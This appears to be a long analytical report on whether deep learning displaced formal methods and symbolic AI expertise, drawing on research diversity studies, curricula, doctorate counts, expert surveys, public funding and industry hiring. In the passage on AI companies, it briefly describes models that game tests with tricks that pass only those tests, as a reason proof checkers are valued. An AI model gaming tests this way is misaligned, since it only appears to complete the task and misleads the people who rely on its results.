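Measured diversity grew most during the first five years of deep learning's dominance, which fits poorly with a simple account in which deep learning narrowed AI from 2012 onwards. The likely reason is that researchers were applying deep learning to more and more subjects, and topics include subjects as well as methods. A network that reads brain scans and a network that translates Chinese belong to two topics, though their makers may have had exactly the same training. Thematic diversity can therefore rise while the range of methods shrinks, and methods matter more to the loss of expertise.

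The study has some evidence on methods. Topics typical of the site's general AI category, which tend to be more symbolic, lost share, while topics from computer vision and language grew rapidly. Statistical methods other than deep learning declined slightly from the mid-2010s. Klinger and colleagues also mapped which topics appear together. Symbolic and statistical topics dominated their map for 2013–2016, but by 2019–2020 vision, language and security were much more prominent. The average number of steps from one topic to another also fell from 5.8 to 5.2.

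But categories are a poor guide to the methods researchers use. Topics typical of the "neural and evolutionary computing" category also lost share in the 2010s, during a boom in neural networks. The researchers attribute this to people developing neural techniques in vision and language instead. Symbolic work could similarly have moved into other fields, such as software engineering.

The loss of share does not mean fewer symbolic papers, since 94 per cent of the AI papers in the collection date from after 2012. Even if a topic's share had fallen fifteenfold, researchers would have posted about as many papers on it after 2012 as in all the years before. The paper reports a decline but does not suggest one that steep. However, the collection's growth overstates the growth in research, because part of the increase came from researchers starting to post preprints.

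#### Companies and universities

Companies made up about 10 per cent of the participants in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects on the site. Klinger and colleagues compared papers from after 2015 with and without a company author, drawing repeated samples of 1,000 from each group so that group size would not affect the results. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, information retrieval and the hardware that deep learning needs. They did relatively little work on symbolic methods, other statistical methods, health or ethics.

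A second test compared 188 organisations while allowing for how much each had published. Its results mostly agreed with the first test's, but the evidence was weak. Of the twelve estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, only three were more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The narrowest group included four universities (MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley) as well as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

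The companies' narrow focus may spread through their influence. Papers with a company author received about 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest, and a gap remained after the researchers controlled for topic and year. Six in ten company papers also had a university co-author. But this is a correlation, so companies may be steering professors towards deep learning or seeking out those who already do it.

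Institutions with more diverse research may not be healthier. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may reflect inertia, or a lack of the skills and computers that newer methods require. A small department that still works on older techniques would get the same diversity score whether it was protecting valuable knowledge or couldn't afford to do anything else.

#### What preprints leave out

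Preprints are a convenient but uneven record of AI research, because some research communities began posting them earlier than others. Most papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are posted as preprints. If logicians were slower to post, the data exaggerate deep learning's share, and their later arrival would look like growing diversity. Sampling the same number of papers from each year does not fix this, because the sample still reflects who posted that year. Companies also leave some results unpublished. Klinger and colleagues expect this missing work to be mostly applied and think including it would have lowered the measured diversity.

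A bigger problem for formal methods is how the count defines AI. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, report on a Stanford workshop of more than 150 experts, where "What is AI?" came first among six unsolved measurement problems. One participant, Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, warned against filtering out work that is closely related to a field but falls outside its definition. Verification is a good example, because researchers usually post it under logic or programming languages, which are not among the four categories that Klinger and colleagues started from. The number of verification specialists could have halved or doubled by 2020 with hardly any effect on the Klinger study's results.

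### Computer science up to 2025

A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers all of computer science, so it includes formal methods. It analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science and the rest in mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

They counted how often each technical term appeared in each paper, rather than using a topic model. The terms came from the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of papers, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. For example, if half the technical terms in each of two papers are "neural network", and the other half are "brain scan" in one and "translation" in the other, the distance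 between them is √0.5, or about 0.71.

Bekkerman and colleagues measured diversity as the average over 100,000 random pairs of papers a year. The Rao–Stirling index applies the same idea to topics.

The average distance between computer science papers fell by 0.016 over the decade, at a nearly constant rate, while in mathematics and physics it hardly changed. Two random papers have so little in common that the average is always close to 1, so even a small fall can mean a large relative increase in overlap. If the average started at about 0.98, its gap from 1 grew from 0.02 to 0.036. By that measure, computer science papers overlap nearly twice as much as they did in 2015, though most pairs still share very little.

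The convergence was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so language models used as writing assistants did not start it. Afterwards it slowed from about 0.0019 a year to 0.0011, though three years of data are too few to support a firm conclusion. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the convergence to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. Between 2015 and 2025, "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st among the most common terms, and "language model" from 970th to 28th. "Machine learning" was sixth in both years.

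Some of the convergence may be superficial. In the health and life sciences, diversity also seemed to be falling, but most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases such as "conflict of interest". They did not filter computer science papers this way, and those papers have also become more uniform. The share that follow a standard seven-part layout rose from 1 to 19 per cent. Reference lists almost doubled in length, and the full name of the NeurIPS conference rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms, presumably because so many papers cite work presented there. Papers on different problems will look more alike if they both end with a long list of references to the same conference.

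The result also does not show that AI itself has narrowed. If AI grew from a third of computer science papers to two-thirds, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 1/9 to 4/9. The average distance between papers would probably fall even if AI research remained as varied as before. AI may have kept most of its internal variety while becoming a larger part of computer science, which would reconcile the two studies.

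That kind of takeover could be more serious for formal methods than a narrowing within AI, since most formal methods specialists work in computer science outside AI. But this measure is also an average that depends on shares. After 2022, Asia alone published about 4,500 more computer science papers each year than the year before. If most of the additional papers were about deep learning, they would lower the average even if the number of verification papers did not fall.

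### What AI researchers think

Surveys can show whether researchers believe the field has neglected something it needs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of the field, and one of the report's 17 chapters is about the diversity of research approaches. In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) said it was essential for basic research funding to support many approaches, and pointed out that neural networks were once underappreciated.

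The panel's survey drew 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The panel asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques an AI system would need to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least 50 per cent, and a quarter said at least 75 per cent.

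Most respondents thought that human-level reasoning would require much of what the field had moved away from. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

These percentages need caution because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only slightly more than 55 per cent chose reasoning. The 61.8 per cent is therefore roughly 160 people, about a third of the sample. Most of those who answered the reasoning questions also said the topic was relevant to their own research, so they had some reason to think it important. It is also hard to say what "50 per cent symbolic" would mean in a working system, since it could refer to half the code, half the computation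 or half the ideas.

Some of the best-known researchers disagree with the majority. Scientific American reported that Yann LeCun had described neuro-symbolic approaches as "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, and that Rich Sutton still thought the bitter lesson applied. The survey predates much of deep learning's recent success at proving theorems, which might have changed some answers.

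Respondents valued formal guarantees much less than symbolic techniques in general. When asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, 77.5 per cent chose the ability to incorporate knowledge, 37.4 per cent guaranteed correctness, and 23.7 per cent the use of a formal system and a solver. The chapter on reasoning links this to the recent focus on generative AI and says that formal reasoning is "considerably less in vogue". It suggests that the field should do more to explain what formal techniques have achieved.

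That may be good advice, but the question was about the meaning of a word. People often reason without guaranteeing that their conclusions are correct, so a verification specialist could have given the same answer as everyone else.

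## What universities teach and whom they train

A subject can go out of fashion among researchers and still have plenty of specialists, as long as universities teach it and students choose it for their doctorates. Darwiche, an AI researcher at UCLA, thinks AI departments interrupted the supply of specialists once before, when they dropped nearly all their logic after the field turned to probability.

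### A community bullied by success

Darwiche argues that when an approach succeeds, companies exploit it, which changes the jobs on offer and the subjects graduate students want to study. Professors who work on something else still have to win grants, publish papers and attract students, so they go along with the shift. Each of these decisions makes sense for the person who makes it, but together they can leave too few people working on what the field will need later.

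Symbolic AI researchers did some of the bullying too. In the era of expert systems, Stanford offered a master's degree in AI with looser course requirements than its computer science degree. Students spent the second year building an expert system, and one justification for the separate degree was that classical computer science techniques could harm the thinking this required. Darwiche was in the last class before the programme ended. Much later he met a young machine learning researcher who, as a doctoral student, had apparently faced similar pressure from specialists in support vector machines. Another young researcher told him that top conferences would no longer publish a vision paper without a deep learning component.

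The harm from neglecting logic became clear when AI researchers wanted to attach probabilities to statements more complicated than "It will rain tomorrow". "Everyone who shares an office with a flu patient catches flu" is about all the members of a group, and handling it properly takes first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". Darwiche writes that skill in first-order logic had almost vanished from the AI community by then, and that some of the new work looked naive beside what early AI researchers could have done.

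Darwiche's account is a good example of how a lost skill can matter decades later, but it is one man's testimony. He doesn't name departments or count courses, and his own speciality, automated reasoning, was one of the fields that lost ground. He also describes only the AI community, and logicians in mathematics departments and programming languages groups may have carried on as before. Since the loss he describes came before deep learning, deep learning can at most have prevented a recovery.

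### Hours in the curriculum guidelines

The closest thing to a count of what students learn comes from the guidelines for undergraduate computer science degrees that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish about once a decade. Universities around the world use these guidelines. The two organizations produced the latest version, CS2023, with AAAI to replace the 2013 guidelines (ACM, 2024).

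In *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, Eaton and Epstein compare the classroom hours for AI in the 2013 and 2023 curriculum guidelines. The 2013 guidelines had no AI hours in the part of the degree required of every student and ten in a second tier, which Eaton and Epstein describe as required of about 80 per cent of students. The 2023 guidelines have 16 hours for everyone and 18 more for students who study AI in depth.

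| Topic | 2013, second tier | 2023, all students | 2023, extra for AI students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and societal impact | – | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 18 |

A student who takes everything in the 2023 version gets four hours of knowledge representation, up from three in 2013. But knowledge representation's share of the AI hours fell from 30 to 12 per cent, while machine learning's share rose from 20 to 29 per cent.

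The syllabus is less reassuring, because a student could complete all the AI in the guidelines with less than an hour on how to write knowledge down in logic. One of the two hours for all students is a review of probability, shared with the mathematics course. The other hour has to cover symbolic and logical representations, representations that networks learn, probabilistic models drawn as graphs, and Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities in light of evidence. The two extra hours for AI students are entirely about probability and decision-making.

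Search, which has more hours than any other topic, partly makes up for this. Through it, AI students learn about constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that meet a list of conditions, as in a Sudoku puzzle. A SAT solver does something similar.

ACM's 2023 guidelines make "a slight reduction on symbolic methods" to give students a better understanding of neural networks and other methods that learn their own representations. The committee kept some symbolic material because people use these methods in practice, because they can do things that others can't, and because newer systems combine the two approaches. This is the most direct evidence that deep learning has displaced older material from teaching, since the committee itself gave the reason for the cut.

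The cut was small, though, and an hour of undergraduate lectures probably has little effect on who becomes a specialist. The guidelines also set minimums, which the committee kept low so that small colleges could meet them. Logical representation and reasoning is one of seven optional AI units. Eaton and Epstein expect that larger universities could turn most of the units into full courses, but the guidelines don't show how many do.

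The AI hours matter much less for formal methods, because students mostly study the subject elsewhere in the degree. ACM recommends 270 hours for all students, including 55 for mathematics and statistics, 21 for programming languages and only 6 for software engineering. Six hours would allow little more than an introduction to verification, and they also have to cover the rest of software engineering.

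Courses that depend on logic also face a pressure that has little to do with trends in AI. ACM notes that many students arrive with inadequate mathematics, and says that mathematics should not keep otherwise well-qualified students out of computer science. Machine learning has increased the amount of mathematics that students need, but it relies mainly on statistics, calculus and linear algebra, so a student can become much better at mathematics without getting any closer to writing a proof about a program.

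### Counting doctorates

Most specialists come out of doctoral programmes, where the overall numbers are healthy. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey covers university computing departments in North America every year. *Doctoral Programs*, part of the 2025 edition, follows 63 departments that reported complete figures every year from 2020. They awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025, a rise of 51 per cent and a record.

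With that much growth, a specialism could fall from 3 to 2 per cent of doctorates and still produce about 27 new specialists in each year.

Figures for the share of computing doctorates in each specialism are hard to find. According to the Computing Research Association, AI and machine learning were the largest group in 2025. In an earlier edition of the survey, reported by Inside Higher Ed, they made up 28 per cent of new doctorates in computing, followed by human–computer interaction, security, software engineering, and robotics and vision. These categories are too broad to test the claim about lost expertise. A thesis on knowledge representation would presumably count as AI, along with those on deep learning, while one on verification might count as software engineering, security or something else. The number of theses in either specialism could therefore halve or double without changing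 the order of the categories.

The latest edition also makes trends in doctoral specialities harder to follow. The Computing Research Association explains in an appendix that it redesigned the survey report and moved the specialities from a table to a chart. The chart covers only 2025, whereas many of the others go back to 2020, so readers have to compile any trend from older editions.

Doctorate figures are slow to reflect changes in what students choose to study. The degrees in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* are from the academic year 2024–25, and the association attributes the record to large intakes between 2020 and 2022. Most of those students started before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so if the boom in language models has drawn students away from logic, most of the effect does not yet show in the figures.

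Admissions are a faster indicator, and they have fallen. The 63 departments took in 1,714 new computer science doctoral students in 2021 and 1,446 in 2025, a drop of 16 per cent, though still more than in 2020. Applications for computing doctorates in the same group of departments rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. The number of applicants may have grown less, because one person can apply to several universities. Still, the number of places, rather than demand, seems to limit admissions. If so, the next generation's specialisms depend heavily on which professors have places to offer.

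Shorter degrees change more quickly with fashion. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that the number of AI master's graduates in the United States nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* found that between 3 and 15 per cent of departments, depending on the level of the degree, had their own AI degree in 2025, and another 4 to 19 per cent were planning one. Some of this growth may come from students who would once have taken a computer science degree with AI courses and now take an AI degree instead. That change could still matter for formal methods, because a separate AI degree may leave out the software engineering and programming languages courses where students would have met the subject.

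Even an accurate count of new doctorates would not show whether a specialism is shrinking, because that also depends on how many people leave. Suppose a specialism has 600 people, half of them in universities, and careers last 30 years. About 20 people retire each year, so 25 new doctorates a year are enough for it to grow. But among people who earned computing doctorates from American universities in 2025 and whose jobs were known, only about a third went into academia. At that rate, universities would gain about 8 of the 25 and lose 10 people to retirement. The specialism as a whole would grow for a while even as the number of people teaching it fell.

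### What formal methods experts saw in 2020

Formal methods has no equivalent of the Taulbee Survey, but it has a careful survey of expert opinion. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* marked the 25th anniversary of a conference on industrial uses of the subject. In June 2020, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol sent 30 questions to 170 leading specialists and received 130 responses, including three from winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

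Half of the experts said that universities paid too little attention to teaching formal methods. Another 31.5 per cent thought the attention was sufficient but scattered. Nine thought it was about right, two thought there was too much, and the rest had no opinion.

The experts largely agreed on what universities should do. About 80 per cent wanted formal methods taught in both bachelor's and master's degrees, while only 31.5 per cent chose doctoral studies. Garavel and colleagues comment that students who start only at the doctorate don't have time to become good enough for international research. About 84 per cent of the experts wanted specialist courses for a few students and a gentle introduction for many more. Three-quarters thought students should use the tools in laboratory exercises on concrete applications, and nobody wanted to leave tools out of the course.

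The experts agreed less in their comments. Several warned that a short overview is more likely to disappoint students than to win them over. Another regretted that education in formal methods "frightens off students and puts them off for life". These complaints describe opposite problems, since a course can put students off by being too shallow to be useful or too hard to finish.

In their introduction, Garavel and colleagues write that formal methods courses are shrinking at many universities, "likely because they are deemed too difficult". They mention AI in connection with industry, where companies were giving engineers with formal methods expertise other priorities. To explain why universities neglect the subject, the experts mentioned staff who don't know about it, crowded degree programmes, students with uneven preparation, and new fashions such as heuristic and agile approaches. Agile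 development, which builds software in short cycles with frequent changes, has little to do with neural networks. Deep learning may contribute to the crowding, because a new machine learning course has to displace something else in the timetable. But in 2020 the experts, who had the most reason to complain about deep learning, mostly blamed other things for the state of their courses.

The survey is weak evidence of decline. Specialists in almost any subject would say that universities should teach more of it, and the organisers asked these questions only once, so the answers can't show a trend. The survey also predates AI systems that are good at writing proofs, which may have changed what a course should contain. Five years later, *It Takes a Village* described many computer science programmes as adding formal methods. Both accounts could be true if specialist courses were shrinking while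 short introductions spread through courses on other subjects.

There is even less information about knowledge representation. In a manifesto from a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, Delgrande and colleagues blame machine learning for a fall in students and posts but give no figures. Still, their complaint is consistent with the curriculum guidelines, in which a committee reduced symbolic methods to make room for neural networks. The case that deep learning displaced teaching is therefore stronger for knowledge representation than for formal methods, though it doesn't include a count of specialists in either field.

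### People who know both fields

A field can also be short of experts without having lost any. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examined the use of machine learning in systems that can injure or kill people when they fail, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. The committee, which had funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering.

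Machine learning researchers and safety engineers learn to work in very different ways. To build a pedestrian detector, a machine learning researcher typically starts with labelled pictures and tries to raise the detector's accuracy on them. A safety engineer would first ask which weather, lighting and kinds of road user the pictures must cover, and how much harm each type of mistake could do. The National Academies committee makes the same contrast about data in general, noting that machine learning usually assumes somebody has already collected it. The two groups also differ on testing. Machine learning research mostly evaluates the model, but a car with an accurate detector can still be dangerous if its brakes respond too late.

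The National Academies committee called for graduate courses that combine machine learning with system safety, security and how people and machines work together. It found that courses on safe autonomy and trustworthy AI were emerging in the United States, but thought a broader effort was needed. It also wanted computer science departments and AI programmes to teach safety engineering, and recommended training for working engineers and regulators. Jonathan How, a committee member, says in the Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that companies could teach their current engineers about safety regulations and how to build them into their work.

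All this supports the view that AI safety lacks trained people, but not that deep learning drove them out. The engineers the committee wants have never existed in large numbers. Safety engineering is also broader than formal methods. It includes analysing hazards, testing and complying with standards, and someone could excel at all of these without ever using a proof assistant. If the committee is right, bringing back the logic courses of the 1980s would meet only a small part of the need, and logicians who know nothing about training data would need new skills too.

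### Other explanations

Perhaps formal methods was always a small field. In the 2020 survey, 38.5 per cent of the experts preferred the statement that academics should build usable tools because formal methods are too involved, and the market too small, for most companies. If the field was just as small before deep learning, it has not shrunk. It could still be too small for what AI developers now want from it, but the shortage would then come from rising demand.

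The difficulty of learning the tools is a better-supported explanation. When Garavel and colleagues asked experts what limits the use of formal methods in industry, they most often chose engineers' lack of training (71.5 per cent), followed by the limitations and poor maintenance of academic tools (66.9 per cent) and the steep learning curve (63.8 per cent). These barriers existed before deep learning became dominant, and they would keep most students away even without it.

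Employers may also have given students little reason to study formal methods. In the same survey, 57.7 per cent of respondents said managers were unaware of the subject. One expert suggested measuring its impact by job offers for people who know it, software licences and research contracts, and did not see a big impact on any of them. Weak demand and a lack of trained engineers can sustain each other, even without any influence from deep learning. A manager who can't find engineers with the right training won't plan a project around formal methods, and a student who sees no such projects will take another course.

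The explanation that students chose better-paid fields is harder to separate from displacement, because pay is one way displacement could happen. Darwiche's account already includes companies changing the job market and, with it, graduate students' interests. But pay could also have drawn students to web companies or finance long before 2012, in which case AI would be only the latest competitor. Testing this would require salaries by specialism. The Computing Research Association publishes academic salaries by rank and type of department, which can't be used to compare the pay of verification specialists with that of people who train neural networks.

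The explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the figures should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Deep learning displaced the specialism | New doctorates fall after 2012, mostly in departments that hired many deep learning researchers |
| The field was always small | New doctorates were few before 2012 and stay about level |
| The tools are too hard to learn | Many students try an introductory course but few continue, and more continue when the tools improve |
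| Employers rarely ask for the skills | Student numbers follow job advertisements and hold up best in areas with steady demand, such as chip design |
| Students follow pay | Numbers fall in all the poorly paid specialisms, including those with no connection to AI |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and comparing departments could help estimate how much deep learning contributed. In an invented example, a group of departments that hired many deep learning researchers awarded 40 doctorates in verification in the five years before 2012 and 30 in a later period of similar length. Another group hired few such researchers and went from 40 doctorates to 38. If the first group would otherwise have followed the same trend as the second, it would have lost 2 doctorates anyway, and deep learning accounts for the other 8. If both groups had dropped to 30, displacement within departments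 would be a poor explanation, although deep learning could still have drawn students away from both.

A real comparison would be harder to interpret. A department might hire deep learning researchers because its logicians had already retired, and the new hires would then seem to have caused a decline that came before them. The number of doctorates could also rise everywhere and still be lower than it would have been without deep learning, which is a serious possibility when the total has grown by half in five years.

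This comparison needs counts of doctorates by narrow specialism for each department, starting well before 2012, and a record of whom each department hired. The curriculum guidelines and the Taulbee Survey's broad categories don't provide these figures. Researchers could count the doctorates themselves, because universities publish most doctoral theses and an abstract is usually enough to tell a thesis on theorem proving from one on image recognition. The hiring record would take longer, because they would have to reconstruct it from old staff lists and job advertisements.

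## Who funds the work and who hires the specialists

Funding and job openings change before the number of new doctorates does. A professor can usually take on a doctoral student only if somebody pays for the place, and undergraduates notice which subjects lead to good jobs.

### Company money in AI research

Companies have taken over much of AI research since 2000. In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021.

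The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put industry's share of notable new models in 2024 at nearly 90 per cent. The earlier figure covers only the very largest models, so the difference between the two doesn't show that universities were catching up. Industry's share of papers also depends on which ones are counted. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, based on the study by Klinger and colleagues, found that 20 per cent of AI preprints in 2020 had a company author, about half the share at leading conferences.

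The gap in spending is much larger. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets part of one government's budget against spending by companies everywhere, and most of that company spending is not on research. But if only 5 per cent of it had gone to research, that would still be $17 billion, or eleven times the US non-defence figure.

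All this gives students a good reason to choose deep learning. It is much weaker evidence about formal methods, which have other customers and their own public programmes.

### Public programmes for formal methods

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computing research at American universities. Its most direct support for formal methods was the *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* program, which offered $10.5 million a year for about 18 awards. Around nine of these, worth up to $1 million each over four years, required a formal methods specialist to work with a researcher from another part of computing, such as networks or machine learning. Another seven, of up to $150,000 each, helped researchers turn prototypes into tools that other people could use. The last two, of up to $250,000 each, paid for new teaching material.

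A programme that awards nine $1 million grants a year would produce roughly nine new specialists a year if half of each grant pays for doctoral students and a student costs $100,000 a year, including fees and overheads. Each grant would then cover five student-years, or about one doctorate. Nine is a tiny share of new computer science doctorates, but it could be a large share of a specialism that produces a few dozen a year.

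NSF has since archived the call, in June 2025 according to the grants database HigherGov (*Formal Methods in the Field*, 2025). If that date is right, the round planned for February 2026 probably never took place. NSF has also archived its call for *Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning (AIMing)*, a programme on machine-assisted mathematics on which it had expected to spend $5 million to $6 million a year across six to ten awards. Archiving a call doesn't cancel existing grants. In January, UCLA (2026) announced an AIMing grant, shared with Caltech and Brigham Young University, for work on more interpretable and controllable AI models.

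Verification specialists can still apply to NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), a general call that offers $280 million a year across eleven programmes. One of these, Software and Hardware Foundations, covers verification along with the design, operation and evaluation of software and hardware. The two archived programmes together were worth at most $16.5 million a year, about 6 per cent of this budget. The general call could easily replace that funding if reviewers favoured verification, but it doesn't reserve any money for the subject.

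The defence agency DARPA has been another important funder. Its HACMS programme produced verified software that withstood attacks on real vehicles. Later DARPA programmes include PROVERS, which aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary software engineers, and ANSR, which combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge, which gives university projects about $750,000 to $3 million each for one year, according to *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), a blog post by Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications. AI Forge covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. None of these areas is specifically about verification, though a proof that a network resists certain attacks might count as robustness research.

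The EU put about €12 million into TAILOR, a research network that ran from 2020 to 2024 and combined learning with reasoning and optimisation. The largest British programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, has a budget several times as big.

### A smaller supply of grants

American researchers have recently had a harder time winning grants on any subject. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's computing budget from $989 million to $346 million (NSF, *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*). Congress restored most of the agency's money. *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (2026) puts the whole agency's final budget at $8.7 billion, against a request of $3.9 billion.

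NSF had awarded 6,200 grants by mid-September, down from 8,600 a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). Granted counted 474 new computing grants by 19 August, 43 per cent below the average for the same point in 2021 to 2024.

Part of this drop comes from NSF paying for most grants in full at the start, where it used to pay for many of them year by year, so the same budget covers fewer new grants. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news summary of a *Nature* story, describes this change but gives more weight to $1 billion that the agency put into a central account. An NSF employee said most of that money would go to a programme for fields such as advanced materials and AI.

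NSF has also moved money between its directorates. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the six older research directorates, including computing, lost 16 per cent of their funding between 2024 and 2026, although the agency's total research budget was the same in both years. Funding for the directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46 per cent.

These cuts reached sociology and geology as well as computing, so they are poor evidence that deep learning displaced formal methods. They could still harm formal methods more than deep learning. A deep learning professor who loses a grant can probably find a company to pay for students or lend computers, but a professor who studies the theory behind proof assistants has fewer companies to ask.

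Small fields also depend on officials who know them. Brass writes that NSF has not hired anyone since the current administration took office, and that the remaining staff now run programmes where they have no connection to the researchers. An official who doesn't know a field will struggle to choose reviewers who can recognise a good proposal in it.

The White House has asked for similar cuts in 2027, including 63 per cent from computing, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Brass reports that the share of proposals funded across NSF would fall from 18 to 7 per cent. A professor who submits one proposal a year would then wait about 14 years for a grant on average, up from between five and six now. Few professors could keep a doctoral group going that long without a grant.

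### The £18 million that ARIA moved

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has instead put more money into mathematical tools because deep learning progressed so quickly. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while meeting mathematical safety guarantees.

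ARIA first divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI systems that could use the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner would have started work at the beginning of 2026.

ARIA never chose a recipient for the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the money was meant to fund. As the application deadline approached, he told colleagues that he would probably not select anybody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just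 stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

The money went to the mathematical tools. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, published in May 2026, gives the pace of AI progress as the reason for the move. The plan also drops an earlier hope that countries would soon agree to release powerful AI only through systems that verify its outputs. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with computer security.

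The £18 million for the tools is about 31 per cent of the programme's budget. It was also a big increase on the £14.2 million that Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) had advertised in early 2025 for teams to build the software for storing and checking proofs and its user interfaces.

ARIA also changed which applications it funds. It dropped a second call for projects on physical systems such as energy networks and is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of software and hardware, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. More teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

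ARIA concluded that it no longer needed to pay for machine learning because companies would supply it anyway. A public funder with a small budget gets more for its money by paying for something companies won't build. ARIA's conclusion is good evidence that money for deep learning need not come at the expense of formal methods.

ARIA's programme is weaker evidence that the supply of specialists will grow. ARIA wants teams with deep expertise in formal methods and proof engineering, who will work in eight-week sprints until the programme ends in 2027. A doctorate takes at least three years, so most teams will have to recruit people who already have the skills, although security engineers may learn them by working alongside these specialists. ARIA's longer-term goal is for small human teams to supervise large numbers of AI agents that do the proving, which would require fewer specialists per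 project.

### Companies that hire verification specialists

Chip makers were among the first companies with a strong financial reason to hire verification specialists, because they may have to replace a faulty chip, while software makers can usually send out a correction. In 1994 customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers when dividing, and the recall cost Intel $475 million. That would have paid for 1,900 years of a specialist's work at $250,000 a year.

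Amazon invests in formal methods because of its scale. A fault in the rules that control access to its cloud services could expose many customers' data, and an automated solver can check those rules for each customer without a specialist. For cryptocurrency companies, the risk lies in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. These often cannot be changed after release, so a thief who finds a mistake may be able to empty one within minutes. CertiK, which checks such programs, raised $88 million in 2022 at a valuation of $2 billion, though it also sells ordinary security audits.

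Defence contractors buy and sell the same skills. Galois' *AI + formal methods* lists projects that include verifying old software for private networks, turning written policies into formal specifications, and translating C programs into Rust, a safer language. It also says that AI makes formal methods "easier for non-experts to use". If so, demand for verified software could grow faster than demand for specialists, because each customer would need less of a specialist's time.

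AI companies want proof tools partly to train their models. Dalrymple explains that a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. A model that writes a program to pass a set of tests may find a trick that works only on those tests, but a proof has to cover every case in the specification. AI companies therefore need large collections of specifications and problems with reliable checkers. People who can write good specifications and problems may be valuable to them even if the models do nearly all the proving.

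Investors have also funded companies that combine AI with proof assistants. Harmonic, which builds AI that writes its mathematics in Lean, raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million that November. The second round is more than NSF's two archived programmes would spend in seven years at their full budgets. Axiom, another AI mathematics company, raised $64 million in 2025, and Theorem, which works on verifying AI-written software, raised about $6 million.

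An investment round is a poor measure of jobs, however, because AI companies spend heavily on computing and their mathematical staff may not be formal methods specialists. Axiom's best-known recruit, Ken Ono, who came from the University of Virginia, is a number theorist.

### New specialists or the same ones in new jobs

Company hiring can rise while the number of specialists stays the same. Suppose 100 verification specialists teach at universities, 200 work for companies, and each teacher trains one new PhD graduate every four years, for a total of 25 a year. If companies then hire 20 of the teachers, company employment grows by 10 per cent, which looks like a recovery, but the universities can now train only 20 graduates a year. The drop in graduates would take a few years to appear, because most students who had already started would finish.

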